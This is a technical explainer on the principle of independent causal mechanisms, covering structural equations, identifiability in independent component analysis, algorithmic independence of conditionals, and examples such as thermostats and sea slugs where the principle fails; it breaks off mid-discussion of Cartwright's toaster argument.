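# The principle of independent causal mechanisms and its use as an assumption in representation learning

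## What are causal mechanisms, latent factors and mixing functions?

The principle of independent causal mechanisms (the ICM principle) is the claim that a causal process consists of autonomous modules that neither inform nor influence each other. Researchers formulated it for causal inference, the study of how to determine what causes what. Since 2021 some have also used it in representation learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to recover the hidden factors behind data such as images or sound recordings. There it is an assumption about how each hidden factor affects the data.

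Causal inference and representation learning developed with separate vocabularies. Researchers in causal inference usually start from several measured variables and try to determine which cause which. In representation learning, the causes are unobserved, and researchers measure only their combined effects. In both fields, many incompatible explanations fit the data equally well, and researchers can choose among them only by adding an assumption.

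### Causes, effects and structural equations

Modern causal inference defines causation through interventions, which are changes made to a system. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) say in *From statistical to causal learning* that a variable X has a causal effect on Y if there are two values of X for which setting X to one rather than the other changes the distribution of Y. Causal effects have a direction, whereas correlation is symmetric. Smoking is correlated with yellow teeth, but whitening a smoker's teeth doesn't change how much they smoke.

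Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, write the simplest causal model, with one cause C and one effect E, as two assignments:

$$C := N_C, \qquad E := f_E(C, N_E).$$

Here $N_C$ and $N_E$ are noise variables that stand for everything the model leaves out. They are statistically independent, meaning that their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions. Each line is a structural equation. The symbol := assigns the value of the right-hand side to the variable on the left, as in a computer program. One cannot rearrange a structural equation to solve for C, as one could an ordinary equation, because its direction represents the direction of causation. A causal graph shows this direction with an arrow, C → E.

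Peters and colleagues give a numerical example in which $C := N_C$ and $E := 4C + N_E$, and both noises are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with mean 0 and variance 1. Without intervention, E has mean 0 and variance 17, of which 16 comes from C and 1 from E's own noise. An experimenter who sets C to 2 replaces the assignment for C but not the one for E, so E now has mean 8 and variance 1. An experimenter who sets E to 2 replaces the assignment for E, and C keeps its original distribution. Observing that E equals 2, without intervening, gives evidence about C, whose mean moves to 8/17 and whose variance shrinks to 1/17.

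With more variables, each one gets its own structural equation, which computes it from its direct causes (its "parents" in the graph) and its own noise. If the arrows never form a loop and the noises are jointly independent, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

This is the causal factorisation. Each factor is a mechanism in the original sense of the term, the conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes. For a variable without causes, the factor is its marginal distribution. The ICM principle is a claim about these factors and how they relate. The chain rule of probability works with the variables in any order, so the same joint distribution has many other factorisations. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen call those "entangled" because their factors need not correspond to any physical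 process.

### The same data in both directions

Two variables are enough to show how little the data settle. Take the altitude A and the average temperature T of a country's cities, an example from Peters and colleagues. Their joint density splits in two ways:

$$p(a,t) = p(t \mid a)\,p(a) = p(a \mid t)\,p(t).$$

Both equations hold whatever the numbers are. The left-hand split matches the graph A → T and the right-hand one matches T → A. People know that the first graph is the causal one because they know that raising the ground under a city would make it colder, while heating the city would not change its altitude. A table of altitudes and temperatures does not include the results of such experiments.

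Structural equations are no harder to reverse than factorisations, even though they require a function and an independent noise term. In the numerical case above, one can draw E first, from a Gaussian with variance 17, and then set C := (4/17)E plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1/17. The resulting pairs have exactly the same joint distribution as before, so the two models cannot be distinguished by a sample of any size.

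This also holds beyond the bell curve. Peters and colleagues prove that every joint distribution of two real-valued variables X and Y has a structural equation from X to Y. They draw a noise value N uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of X, and set Y to the corresponding quantile of its distribution given the value of X. For example, Y is the median if N is 0.5 and the top of the lowest tenth if N is 0.1. This construction gives Y the right conditional distribution. Swapping X and Y gives the equation in the other direction.

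A third kind of explanation involves a cause that nobody recorded. Suppose a data set pairs images of handwritten digits with labels. A researcher may have called out the labels for a writer to draw. Or the writer may have chosen each digit, drawn it and noted the label, so that the writer's intention caused both image and label. The two processes can yield the same distribution of pairs, given suitable functions and noises, but intervening to change the label changes the drawing only in the first. Unrecorded causes such as the writer's intention complicate causal inference, and in representation learning all the causes of interest are unrecorded.

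### Latent factors and the mixing function

A latent factor is an unobserved variable that helps to generate the data. Signal processing calls it a source. The standard illustration is the cocktail-party problem, which Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, set out with two people talking at once and two microphones in different places. Write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the voices at some instant and $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the recordings. Each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, with weights that depend on the distances in the room. With the numbers from one of their illustrations,

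$$x_1 = 2s_1 + 3s_2, \qquad x_2 = 2s_1 + s_2.$$

Anyone who knew the four weights could solve for the voices by school algebra. The difficulty is that the weights are unknown too.

The general model is $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{s})$, where **s** contains the latent factors, **x** contains the observations, and **f** is the mixing function (also called the generator or decoder in machine learning). The usual set-up assumes as many observations as factors, a smooth and invertible **f**, and statistically independent factors. Independent component analysis (ICA) is the search for independent factors that explain the observed mixtures in this way. In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) explicitly translate this model into causal terms, with the factors as causes, the observations as effects, and the mixing as the causal process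 between them.

To describe what a single factor does, one needs the Jacobian of **f**, the matrix of its partial derivatives. Its i-th column, $\partial \mathbf{f}/\partial s_i$, shows how the observations move when factor i changes slightly and the other factors stay put. For the two microphones it is

$$\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column, (2, 2), means that the first voice reaches both microphones equally. The second column, (3, 1), means that the second voice reaches the first microphone three times as strongly as the second. Because this mixing is linear, its Jacobian equals the matrix of weights at every point.

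When the mixing is nonlinear, the columns change with the source values. Suppose the second microphone exaggerates loud sounds, so that it records an incoming signal $u = 2s_1 + s_2$ as $u + 0.1u^3$. The columns are still (2, 2) and (3, 1) near silence, but they are (2, 4.4) and (3, 2.2) at $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 0$. The second voice's influence on the second microphone therefore depends on the first speaker's signal.

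### What it means to recover the factors

Recovering the factors depends on a property called identifiability. In its strict form, this means that two different settings of a model's parameters never produce the same distribution of data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates a failure with a simulated coin. A program draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is the same for μ = σ = 1 as for μ = σ = 2. Neither more tosses nor a better algorithm could tell these settings apart, because the defect is in the model.

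ICA can never meet the strict standard, because no amount of data determines the order or scale of the sources. Swapping the speakers along with their columns of the matrix leaves the recordings unchanged. So does doubling the first voice and halving its column from (2, 2) to (1, 1), or flipping the signs of both the voice and its column. The ambiguity of scale grows when **f** may be nonlinear. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent, then so are $h_1(s_1)$ and $h_2(s_2)$ for any functions $h_1$ and $h_2$, so a method might return the logarithm of an object's size when the true factor is the size itself.

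These ambiguities are mostly harmless, since each recovered factor still corresponds to one true factor. Gresele and colleagues therefore call a class of models identifiable if any two members that produce the same distribution of observations differ only by a reordering of the factors and an invertible rescaling of each factor on its own. The definition has to exclude spurious solutions, which are models that fit the data with independent factors that are still mixtures of the true ones.

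### The linear theorem

Suppose the mixing is linear, so that $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{s}$, where **A** is an invertible matrix and the sources are independent and none of them is constant. Then the distribution of **x** determines **A**, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. This result goes back to Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, and Wang and Seigal (2026) restate it in this form in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*.

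Plotting the data shows why the condition on Gaussians is needed. Two independent sources with uniform distributions fill a square. The mixing above turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges run along (2, 2) and (3, 1), so one can read the columns of the matrix off a scatter plot. Two Gaussian sources of equal variance instead form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so a scatter plot of their mixtures does not determine the columns.

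A calculation makes this precise, and for two sources with smooth densities it takes a few lines. It is a special case of a proof by Hyvärinen and colleagues. A linear transformation can always make the observations uncorrelated with unit variance, and after that step the only unknown left is a rotation by some angle θ (possibly with a reflection, which changes nothing below). Suppose a candidate pair of factors $y_1, y_2$ is the true pair turned by θ. Its log density is

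$$\log p(y_1,y_2) = \log p_1(y_1\cos\theta + y_2\sin\theta) + \log p_2(-y_1\sin\theta + y_2\cos\theta).$$

If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent, this must equal a function of $y_1$ plus a function of $y_2$, so its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere:

$$\sin\theta\cos\theta\,\bigl[(\log p_1)''(s_1) - (\log p_2)''(s_2)\bigr] = 0.$$

This holds only if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, in which case the rotation just swaps the factors or flips their signs, or if the bracket vanishes for all $s_1$ and $s_2$. In the second case, both second derivatives must equal the same constant, because $s_1$ and $s_2$ vary freely. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, and only the Gaussian distribution has such a log density. A spurious rotation is therefore possible only if both sources are Gaussian.

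The theorem also reaches back into causal inference. Substituting the first line of the earlier model into the second gives $C = N_C$ and $E = 4N_C + N_E$, which is a linear ICA model with the noises as latent factors and the mixing matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the noises are not Gaussian, ICA recovers this matrix, and the position of the zero shows that C comes before E. The reversal with the coefficient 4/17 worked only because all its variables were Gaussian. In the non-Gaussian case, the quantile construction of Peters and colleagues still gives a backward equation, but that equation is not linear with additive independent noise. Non-Gaussian noise therefore identifies the causal direction only if we already assume that the mechanism is linear.

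That assumption is hard to defend for a camera image, where the position of an object and the direction of the light affect the pixels nonlinearly. Without it, the theorem fails. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that for a general smooth and invertible **f**, infinitely many sets of independent factors fit the same observations. No choice of source distributions removes this ambiguity. One remedy is extra information, such as time stamps or class labels that shift the distributions of the factors. Another is to restrict the mixing function. For example, *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) uses the geometry of the function's Jacobian, favouring solutions in which the factors influence the observations in diverse ways.

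Requiring **f** to be linear was a strong enough constraint to single out the true factors. Can a principle about causal modules, devised for observable causes and effects, supply a weaker constraint that still does so? If it can, is there reason to believe that real mixing functions satisfy that constraint?

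## How is the principle of independent causal mechanisms stated?

Peters and colleagues first state the ICM principle for causal processes in general, as a claim about autonomous modules, and then for probabilities. In the probabilistic form, the modules are the factors of the causal factorisation, and none of these conditional distributions gives information about the others or influences them. For two variables, a cause C and an effect E, the principle reduces to independence between the distribution of the cause, p(c), and the mechanism that produces the effect, p(e | c). Some researchers call this special case "independence of cause and mechanism", which has the same initials.

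The principle concerns the distributions p(a) and p(t | a), and the variables can still be statistically dependent. Altitude and temperature are strongly correlated, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen point out that many variables in a causal graph depend on each other even if all the mechanisms are independent. The distributions are fixed functions, not random variables, and most of the difficulty in making the principle precise is in defining independence between two such functions.

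### Altitude and temperature in two countries

Raising the ground under a city changes the distribution of altitude, p(a), but not the physics that links altitude to temperature (how air pressure falls with height, what the atmosphere consists of, how the winds blow), so the same p(t | a) gives the city's new temperature. The reverse conditional p(a | t) cannot be reused in this way after an intervention on temperature. If engineers heated the city, its altitude would stay the same, but the old p(a | t) would predict a lower one.

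Similar reasoning applies to a comparison of countries. Austrians and Swiss may have founded their cities at somewhat different heights, which would give the two countries different distributions p(a), but the atmosphere works the same way in both. The two joint densities can then share one mechanism:

$$p_{\text{Austria}}(a,t) = p(t \mid a)\,p_{\text{Austria}}(a), \qquad p_{\text{Switzerland}}(a,t) = p(t \mid a)\,p_{\text{Switzerland}}(a).$$

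They cannot in general share the reverse conditional, because Bayes' rule builds the distribution of altitudes into it:

$$p(a \mid t) = \frac{p(t \mid a)\,p(a)}{p(t)}.$$

For example, suppose that cities are either high or low, and that in both countries a high city is cold with probability 0.8 and a low one with probability 0.2. If 50 of every 100 cities in the first country are high, it has 40 cold high cities and 10 cold low ones, so 80% of its cold cities are high. If only 10 of every 100 are high in the second country, it has 8 cold high cities and 18 cold low ones, so only 31% of its cold cities are high. The mechanism is the same in both countries, but the guess that a cold city is high, which is usually right in the first, is usually wrong in the second.

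A researcher with data from both countries could therefore look for the causal direction by checking which conditional stays the same, without moving or heating any city. Peters and colleagues admit that the example is idealised. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (Marx and Vreeken, 2021) restricts its version of the example to cities in the same climate zone. Without such a restriction, p(t | a) would differ between Norway and Kenya, and the model would need latitude as a further cause.

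The principle still applies when the data come from only one country and there is no second conditional to compare, because it also implies that p(t | a) contains no information about p(a).

### What a non-generic coincidence is

Peters and colleagues introduce this idea with an optical illusion, the Beuchet chair. Its separate parts look unconnected from almost everywhere, but from one particular spot they line up and look like an ordinary chair. Viewers assume that an object's shape is independent of where they happen to stand, which vision researchers call the generic viewpoint assumption. Under that assumption, an image of a chair almost always comes from a chair. The illusion works because the viewpoint is matched to the object, which violates the assumption.

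Such an alignment is a non-generic coincidence that occurs for a tiny fraction of viewpoints and disappears when the viewer steps aside. Under the ICM principle, if the distribution of a supposed cause matches the supposed mechanism so closely that a small change to either would destroy the match, this is evidence against that causal direction, or at least suggests a hidden link between the two.

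The chair example also suggests that the independence assumption need not hold exactly. The illusion would be very rare if the viewpoint were chosen uniformly at random, or from any other distribution that isn't concentrated on the special spot. Peters and colleagues conclude that critics of an idealised independence assumption should ask how badly violations affect the inference, since almost no such assumption holds exactly.

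In one example from physics, the coincidence has a direction in time. A beam of particles, all travelling in parallel, hits an object and scatters. The outgoing particles, unlike the incoming ones, contain information about the object's shape. Reversing the process would require a beam so well matched to the object that its particles all left in parallel, and only someone who knew the shape could prepare it. If the incoming beam is the cause and the scattering is the mechanism, then the effect contains information about the mechanism, while the cause normally does not.

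### Separate change, information and noise

The short wording of the principle combines three claims. One is that a module can be changed without changing the others. If each module is a machine with an input and an output, replacing one machine changes what the machines downstream receive, but not how they work. Structural equation models already include this claim, since replacing one equation predicts the result of an experiment only if the other equations still hold. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) accordingly includes modularity in its account of structural causal models and treats the ICM principle as an additional conjecture about how nature is organised.

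The conjecture is mainly that the modules carry no information about each other, so the mechanism that produces an effect should contain none about the mechanism that produced its cause. For example, knowing exactly how altitude determines temperature would not help someone guess where the Swiss built their cities. The effect itself does contain information about its cause, so a thermometer reading helps to estimate the altitude.

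The remaining claim is that the noise terms are statistically independent. Peters and colleagues connect it to the other two by treating noise as a switch. Suppose the noise N in E := f(C, N) takes two values, and E equals 2C for one and −C for the other. The noise then selects one of two deterministic mechanisms. If the noises at two variables were statistically dependent, knowing which mechanism was active at one would help predict which was active at the other, so the mechanisms would no longer be independent. The argument is weaker when the noise only adds a small amount to the output, because the noise then selects among nearly identical mechanisms. Peters and colleagues allow that a weak dependence between noises might be compatible with the principle.

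Peters and colleagues derive the absence of shared information from the possibility of separate change. They argue that if each module can be changed alone, no physical pathway connects them, and there is no reason for unconnected modules to resemble each other. This is plausible, but the conclusion does not strictly follow. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) mentions two machines that emit the same string because the same engineer designed both. An owner could replace either machine without changing the other, yet each carries full information about the other's output.

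Conversely, if p(e | c) contains no information about p(c), then a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. This makes changes unlikely to coincide, but it does not guarantee that anyone can change just one module. Unlike the claim about separate change, the claim about information also applies to a data set in which no mechanism ever changes.

Independent noise terms do not show that the principle holds, although dependent ones (at least strongly dependent ones) violate it. For any pair of variables, the quantile construction from the previous section gives a structural equation with independent noise in each direction. It therefore gives one from temperature to altitude, even though the mechanism in that equation would change from country to country.

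The principle can be read as a claim about the mechanisms themselves or about what an observer knows of them, and Janzing (2021) separates the two in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*. Suppose a cause is an unknown whole number, the mechanism multiplies it by another unknown whole number, and an observer sees only the result, 12. Learning that the cause is 3 then reveals that the multiplier is 4, even if the two numbers were chosen independently. An observer's beliefs about cause and mechanism can therefore start out independent and become dependent once the observer sees data. The algorithmic version of the principle concerns the mechanisms themselves, because it takes them as known and is stated in terms of the length of their descriptions.

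### From economics to description length

The claim about separate change is much older than the principle's name. Peters and colleagues trace it to economists of the 1930s and 1940s, who had to choose a direction for their regressions. A regression of Y on X usually differs from the inverse of a regression of X on Y, and the direction can't be chosen from the data alone. Ragnar Frisch and co-workers associated "structural" equations with autonomy and invariance. They wanted equations that fit past observations and also captured how the variables were connected. Trygve Haavelmo interpreted structural equations as statements about hypothetical controlled experiments. In 1962 Leonid Hurwicz made invariance the definition, calling a system of equations structural if it stays valid under a specified range of modifications.

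Herbert Simon used invariance to test causal direction. In the economist Kevin Hoover's account of the test, which Peters and colleagues follow, X causes Y if an experiment can change the conditional distribution of Y given X without changing the distribution of X. Peters and colleagues add that an experimenter could make the test fail by coordinating several interventions so that the conditional for the wrong causal direction stays constant. They regard such coordination as itself a violation of the principle, at the level of interventions.

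Judea Pearl later applied autonomy to causal graphs, describing each parent-child relationship as a stable physical mechanism that one can imagine changing without changing the others. Most work on these graphs still used only the independence of the noise terms. Jan Lemeire and Erik Dirkx took up the claim about information in 2006, proposing that the shortest description of a joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of its causal conditionals. Janzing and Schölkopf credit them with this postulate and build a general theory around it.

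### Measuring the information in a single object

Shannon's mutual information, the usual measure of statistical dependence, applies to random variables. Comparing p(c) with p(e | c) requires a measure of the information in a single object, so Janzing and Schölkopf use Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(s) of a binary string s is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, print s and stop. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity near one million, because few such sequences can be printed by a program much shorter than the sequence itself. The conditional complexity K(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when given t as input.

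The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is the number of bits that one saves by compressing them together instead of separately:

$$I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y).$$

Two strings are algorithmically independent if their algorithmic mutual information is zero up to a constant. This quantity can also be written as K(y) − K(y | x\*), where x\* is the shortest program for x. Conditioning on x instead of x\* would introduce an error that grows with the logarithm of the string length, because a computer can obtain x from x\* by running the program, but no general method computes x\* from x.

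Two objects can look the same and still share little information. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who each write down the same 1,000 binary digits, which are the beginning of π. A short program prints these digits, so K(x) is small and the mutual information is small too. The two people need not have communicated, because both could easily have thought of π. If the digits had no short description, the mutual information would be close to 1,000 bits and the match would need a causal explanation.

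How much information two objects share also depends on what one takes as background. The genomes of two unrelated people share a great deal of information because both people are human. To test whether two people are related, one should take the human genome as background and measure only what their genomes share beyond it. For this reason, Janzing and Schölkopf call causality relative to background information.

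### The algorithmic Markov condition

With this measure, Janzing and Schölkopf carry over the causal factorisation from random variables to individual strings. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ describe n objects, and let a causal graph without loops connect them. Write $pa_j^*$ for the shortest program that prints all the direct causes of $x_j$. The algorithmic Markov condition is

$$K(x_1,\dots,x_n) \stackrel{+}{=} \sum_{j=1}^{n} K(x_j \mid pa_j^*),$$

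where the plus sign means that both sides agree up to a constant that does not depend on the strings. The most economical way to describe all the objects is to describe how each one arises from its direct causes. For example, suppose a second author borrows from a text and a third author borrows only from the second. Anyone who already has the second text in its shortest form gains nothing from the first when compressing the third. Two objects without any causal connection have to be algorithmically independent.

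The condition follows from a causal model in which a short program computes each $x_j$ from its direct causes and an extra input $n_j$, and the extra inputs are jointly algorithmically independent. The proof adds each $n_j$ to the graph as another cause of $x_j$, then proceeds as it does for ordinary structural equations. The string $n_j$ serves as the noise, but it can also contain the program that turns the causes into $x_j$. Peters and colleagues observe that requiring independent noise is therefore the same as requiring independent information in this setting.

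By itself, the condition cannot distinguish cause from effect for two strings. As Marx and Vreeken explain, information is symmetric:

$$K(x) + K(y \mid x^*) \stackrel{+}{=} K(y) + K(x \mid y^*).$$

Both arrows therefore satisfy the condition equally well, much as both factorisations of a joint density are valid.

### Algorithmic independence of conditionals

The asymmetry appears when one treats the mechanisms themselves as objects. Janzing and Schölkopf describe p(x) as a source that emits values of x and p(y | x) as a machine that converts each one into a value of y. The designs of the source and the machine do not depend on which value is passing between them. If the designs share information, the source and the machine must be causally linked in some way other than through the values sent.

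Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, represent this with a larger graph. Each mechanism becomes a node with an arrow to the observation it helps to produce, and no arrow points to a mechanism. Applying the algorithmic Markov condition to the mechanisms alone, which have no causes in this graph, gives

$$K(P_{X_1 \mid PA_1},\dots,P_{X_n \mid PA_n}) \stackrel{+}{=} \sum_{j=1}^{n} K(P_{X_j \mid PA_j}),$$

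where $PA_j$ stands for the direct causes of $X_j$. A short program can multiply the conditionals to obtain the joint distribution, and another can recover the conditionals from the joint distribution. The left-hand side is therefore the complexity of the joint distribution itself:

$$K(P_{X_1,\dots,X_n}) \stackrel{+}{=} \sum_{j=1}^{n} K(P_{X_j \mid PA_j}).$$

This is the algorithmic independence of conditionals. For a cause $C$ and an effect $E$, it becomes $I(P_C : P_{E \mid C}) \stackrel{+}{=} 0$. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) explains it more informally. If each mechanism is encoded as a bit string, compressing the strings jointly saves no space over compressing them separately.

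The derivation turns a claim about missing causal links into a claim about the length of descriptions. It does not prove the ICM principle, because its conclusion depends on drawing no arrows between mechanisms, which amounts to assuming that nothing has coordinated them. Janzing and Schölkopf recognise the danger of circular reasoning and treat the independence of mechanisms as a first principle.

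That claim has a consequence for causal direction. The backward factors $P_E$ and $P_{C \mid E}$ also determine the joint distribution, so together they cannot have a shorter description than it does. If C causes E and the conditionals are independent, then

$$K(P_C) + K(P_{E \mid C}) \stackrel{+}{\leq} K(P_E) + K(P_{C \mid E}).$$

Methods that compare description lengths, including the one in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026), rely on this inequality. The advantage of the causal direction is limited because each backward factor can be computed from the joint distribution. The right-hand side is therefore at most twice the left-hand side, up to a constant.

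A mixture of two bell curves shows where the extra length comes from. Janzing and Schölkopf let X be a fair coin with values 1 and −1, and let Y be Gaussian with mean μ + λ or μ − λ, depending on the coin, and standard deviation σ. In the causal direction, the distribution of X takes almost no space and the mechanism needs the three numbers μ, λ and σ. In the reverse direction, the distribution of Y has two humps and already needs all three. The conditional distribution of X given Y is an S-shaped curve:

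$$P(X = 1 \mid y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{\lambda(y-\mu)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Describing this curve requires μ again, and also λ/σ². If each number takes 20 bits to describe and none has a shorter description, the causal direction takes about 60 bits and the reverse takes about 100. The two backward factors share about 40 bits.

With μ = 3, λ = 2 and σ = 1, the humps are centred at 1 and 5, and the S-curve crosses one half at exactly 3. If Y caused X, the curve would not have to cross one half midway between the humps or have exactly the right steepness. If it were shifted slightly to one side, the joint distribution would no longer consist of two Gaussians. In the chair example, this match corresponds to the viewpoint from which the pieces look like a chair.

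The linear Gaussian model from the previous section has no such match. In each direction, it has a variance, a coefficient and a noise variance. Each choice of these three numbers in one direction corresponds to exactly one choice in the other, so the backward factors need not fit together in any special way. Marx and Vreeken mention this model as a case where the backward conditionals can also be independent.

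A shorter description in one direction does not establish that this direction is causal. An unrecorded common cause can generate a joint distribution whose shortest description uses neither factorisation, and then the conditionals are dependent in both directions. In that case, Janzing and Schölkopf would reject both causal directions and look for a hidden common cause, selection bias or a causal loop.

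The postulate also refines faithfulness, the older rule of preferring graphs that explain every conditional independence in the data without relying on special parameter values. Suppose X affects Y with coefficient a = 1.7, Y affects Z with coefficient b = 2, and X also affects Z directly with coefficient c = −3.4. The two routes from X to Z cancel, since ab + c = 0, so X and Z appear independent. Both faithfulness and algorithmic independence count against this graph, the latter because anyone who knows b and c can compute a.

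If a = −1 and b = c, the routes cancel again, but −1 is so simple that knowing b and c does not shorten its description, so the algorithmic postulate is not violated. Peters and colleagues consider this an advantage, because coefficients such as −1 are common. For example, every euro spent reduces the money left by exactly one euro. The postulate also counts against near-cancellations, although these leave X and Z weakly dependent and so do not violate faithfulness.

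### Why nobody can compute it

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A programmer could add a few lines that went through all strings in order and printed the first one with a complexity above one million bits. The extended program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print. Finding a program that prints a string shows that the string's complexity is at most the program's length, but in general there is no way to confirm that no shorter program exists.

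A separate problem is that complexity depends on the choice of Turing machine, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching machines adds at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that translates between them. This constant is negligible for strings of billions of bits, but it could easily exceed the 40 shared bits in the Gaussian example. The argument there is safe only if the parameters need long descriptions, so that the shared part can grow while the constant stays the same.

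Janzing and Schölkopf therefore interpret exact statements as being about sequences of increasingly complex strings. For fixed objects, they let the threshold for dependence vary with the context, as statisticians do with significance levels. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) defines two strings as independent if they share at most k bits, and calculates how much accuracy the usual rules for conditional independence lose under this definition.

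A probability distribution is also not a string, and *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) notes that K accepts only strings as input. A coin might land heads with a probability whose digits no program can generate, and its distribution would then have infinite complexity even though a coin seems simple. Describing probabilities to a chosen accuracy avoids this, but the complexity then depends on that accuracy. Researchers also never have the true distribution and must estimate it from a finite sample.

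For these reasons, every application replaces algorithmic independence with something a computer can evaluate, such as code length within a fixed family of models. Gresele and colleagues make the same point before introducing their own criterion for mixing functions. Each replacement adds assumptions that are not in the original principle, and Peters and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct formalisation.

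## When does the principle fail for causal systems?

Under any formalisation, the ICM principle is likely to fail when something has adjusted the parts of a system to one another. The principle claims that mechanisms change separately, share no information and have independent noises. Thermostats, organisms and machines violate different ones of these claims.

### A heater that hides the weather

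Take a room whose heating system has an outdoor sensor and turns up the heat when the weather gets colder. (An ordinary thermostat measures the room itself, which makes the causal graph a loop unless each variable carries a time stamp.) Let O be the outdoor temperature, H the heater's output in kilowatts and R the room temperature, all as deviations from their averages, and suppose that

$$H := -0.2\,O + N_H, \qquad R := 0.6\,O + 3H + N_R.$$

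If the heater's output stayed fixed, a drop of 5 degrees outside would cool the room by 3 degrees. But the controller responds to the drop with one extra kilowatt, which warms the room by 3 degrees. Substituting the equation for H into the one for R gives

$$R = 0.6\,O + 3(-0.2\,O + N_H) + N_R = 3N_H + N_R,$$

and the weather has disappeared. With standard deviations of 5 degrees for O, 0.1 kilowatts for $N_H$ and 0.4 degrees for $N_R$, the room temperature has a standard deviation of only 0.5 degrees. It is statistically independent of the weather, although the weather affects it along two paths.

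Search methods can also infer the wrong graph from the data. Among hours with the same heater output, the outdoor and room temperatures have a correlation of about 0.6, because only the direct path is left. If two variables are independent overall but dependent given a third, methods that assume faithfulness treat both as causes of the third. They would conclude here that the room temperature influences the heater and that the heater has no effect on the room.

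Only the claim about information fails here. The noises are independent by construction, and the owner can change either mechanism alone. For example, insulating the walls might lower the coefficient 0.6 to 0.3 and leave the controller as it was, so the room would get warmer in cold weather. But anyone who knows the 0.6 and the 3 can work out the −0.2 by division. And if an installer retunes the controller after every building job, the two mechanisms will change together from one data set to the next, even though it is physically possible to change just one.

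### Why selection makes cancellation likely

A standard reason for ignoring exact cancellations is that they are so improbable. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that the coefficients of a linear model that cancel exactly have measure zero, so coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range would almost surely not cancel. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, accepts the proof but disputes its relevance. Rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people encounter them all the time because they don't find numbers by drawing them at random from the number line.

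Andersen's main example is the sea slug. On reefs, where salinity hardly changes, slugs cope by letting their cells exchange salt and water with the sea. In estuaries, salinity swings with the tides and seasons, and this exchange would move too much salt and water. Estuary slugs can also seal their mantle against the water, and two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the balance of sodium and potassium steady. External salinity affects the cells in several ways, but within the range of salinities the slugs live in, the cells' internal salinity is statistically independent of it.

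If the pumps in some early population of animals had come in every combination of strengths, most of the animals would have died quickly of an ion imbalance, and most survivors would have had matching pumps. Selection therefore concentrates the coefficients around the values considered negligible in the measure-zero argument.

As with the heater, the claim about information fails, because the strength of one pump is evidence about the other. Unlike the heater, whose cancellation works for any distribution of outdoor temperatures, the slugs also violate the two-variable form of the principle, because the distribution of the cause contains information about the mechanism. A biologist who had only the salinity readings from a stretch of coast could make a good guess at whether its slugs seal their mantles. The claim about separate change probably still holds in the laboratory, where a drug might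 block one pump and leave the other running.

Andersen argues that even if biological balances are never exact, researchers often cannot detect the mismatch. It may be smaller than the measurement error, and a process that returns to equilibrium within 50 milliseconds looks constant to an instrument that takes a reading every 500. Detecting the mismatch takes the right intervention at the right moment, and choosing it requires knowledge of the causal graph the researcher is trying to find. *When Dependence Disappears* argues that nonlinear dynamical systems have a structural tendency towards such near-independence. Whether the balance is exact matters even less for the ICM principle, since two mechanisms that nearly match already share information.

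Still, evolution does not always work against the principle. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward note in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation* that biologists also commonly use evolution to explain why organisms have modular parts. So it would be hard to predict from selection alone whether two particular mechanisms in an organism are independent.

### The dispute over modularity

The claim that mechanisms can change separately also has critics. Philosophers call this property modularity, and Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, makes it part of the definition of a mechanism, whose parts must in principle be independently changeable. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defend a related rule, the causal Markov condition, which underlies the causal factorisation. Under this condition, a variable is statistically independent of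 everything except its own effects, given its direct causes. They argue that the condition is implicit in the view that people can use causes to manipulate their effects, and that nobody can give up one without the other.

Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, uses a toaster to argue against the claim that every effect has a cause of its own, which can set it to any value in its range without changing the other effects. In a structural equation, the noise term plays this role. When the bread is done, a lever in the toaster moves, which pushes the rack and also breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so as long as the toaster is intact, the rack moves exactly as the lever does and has no cause of its own.

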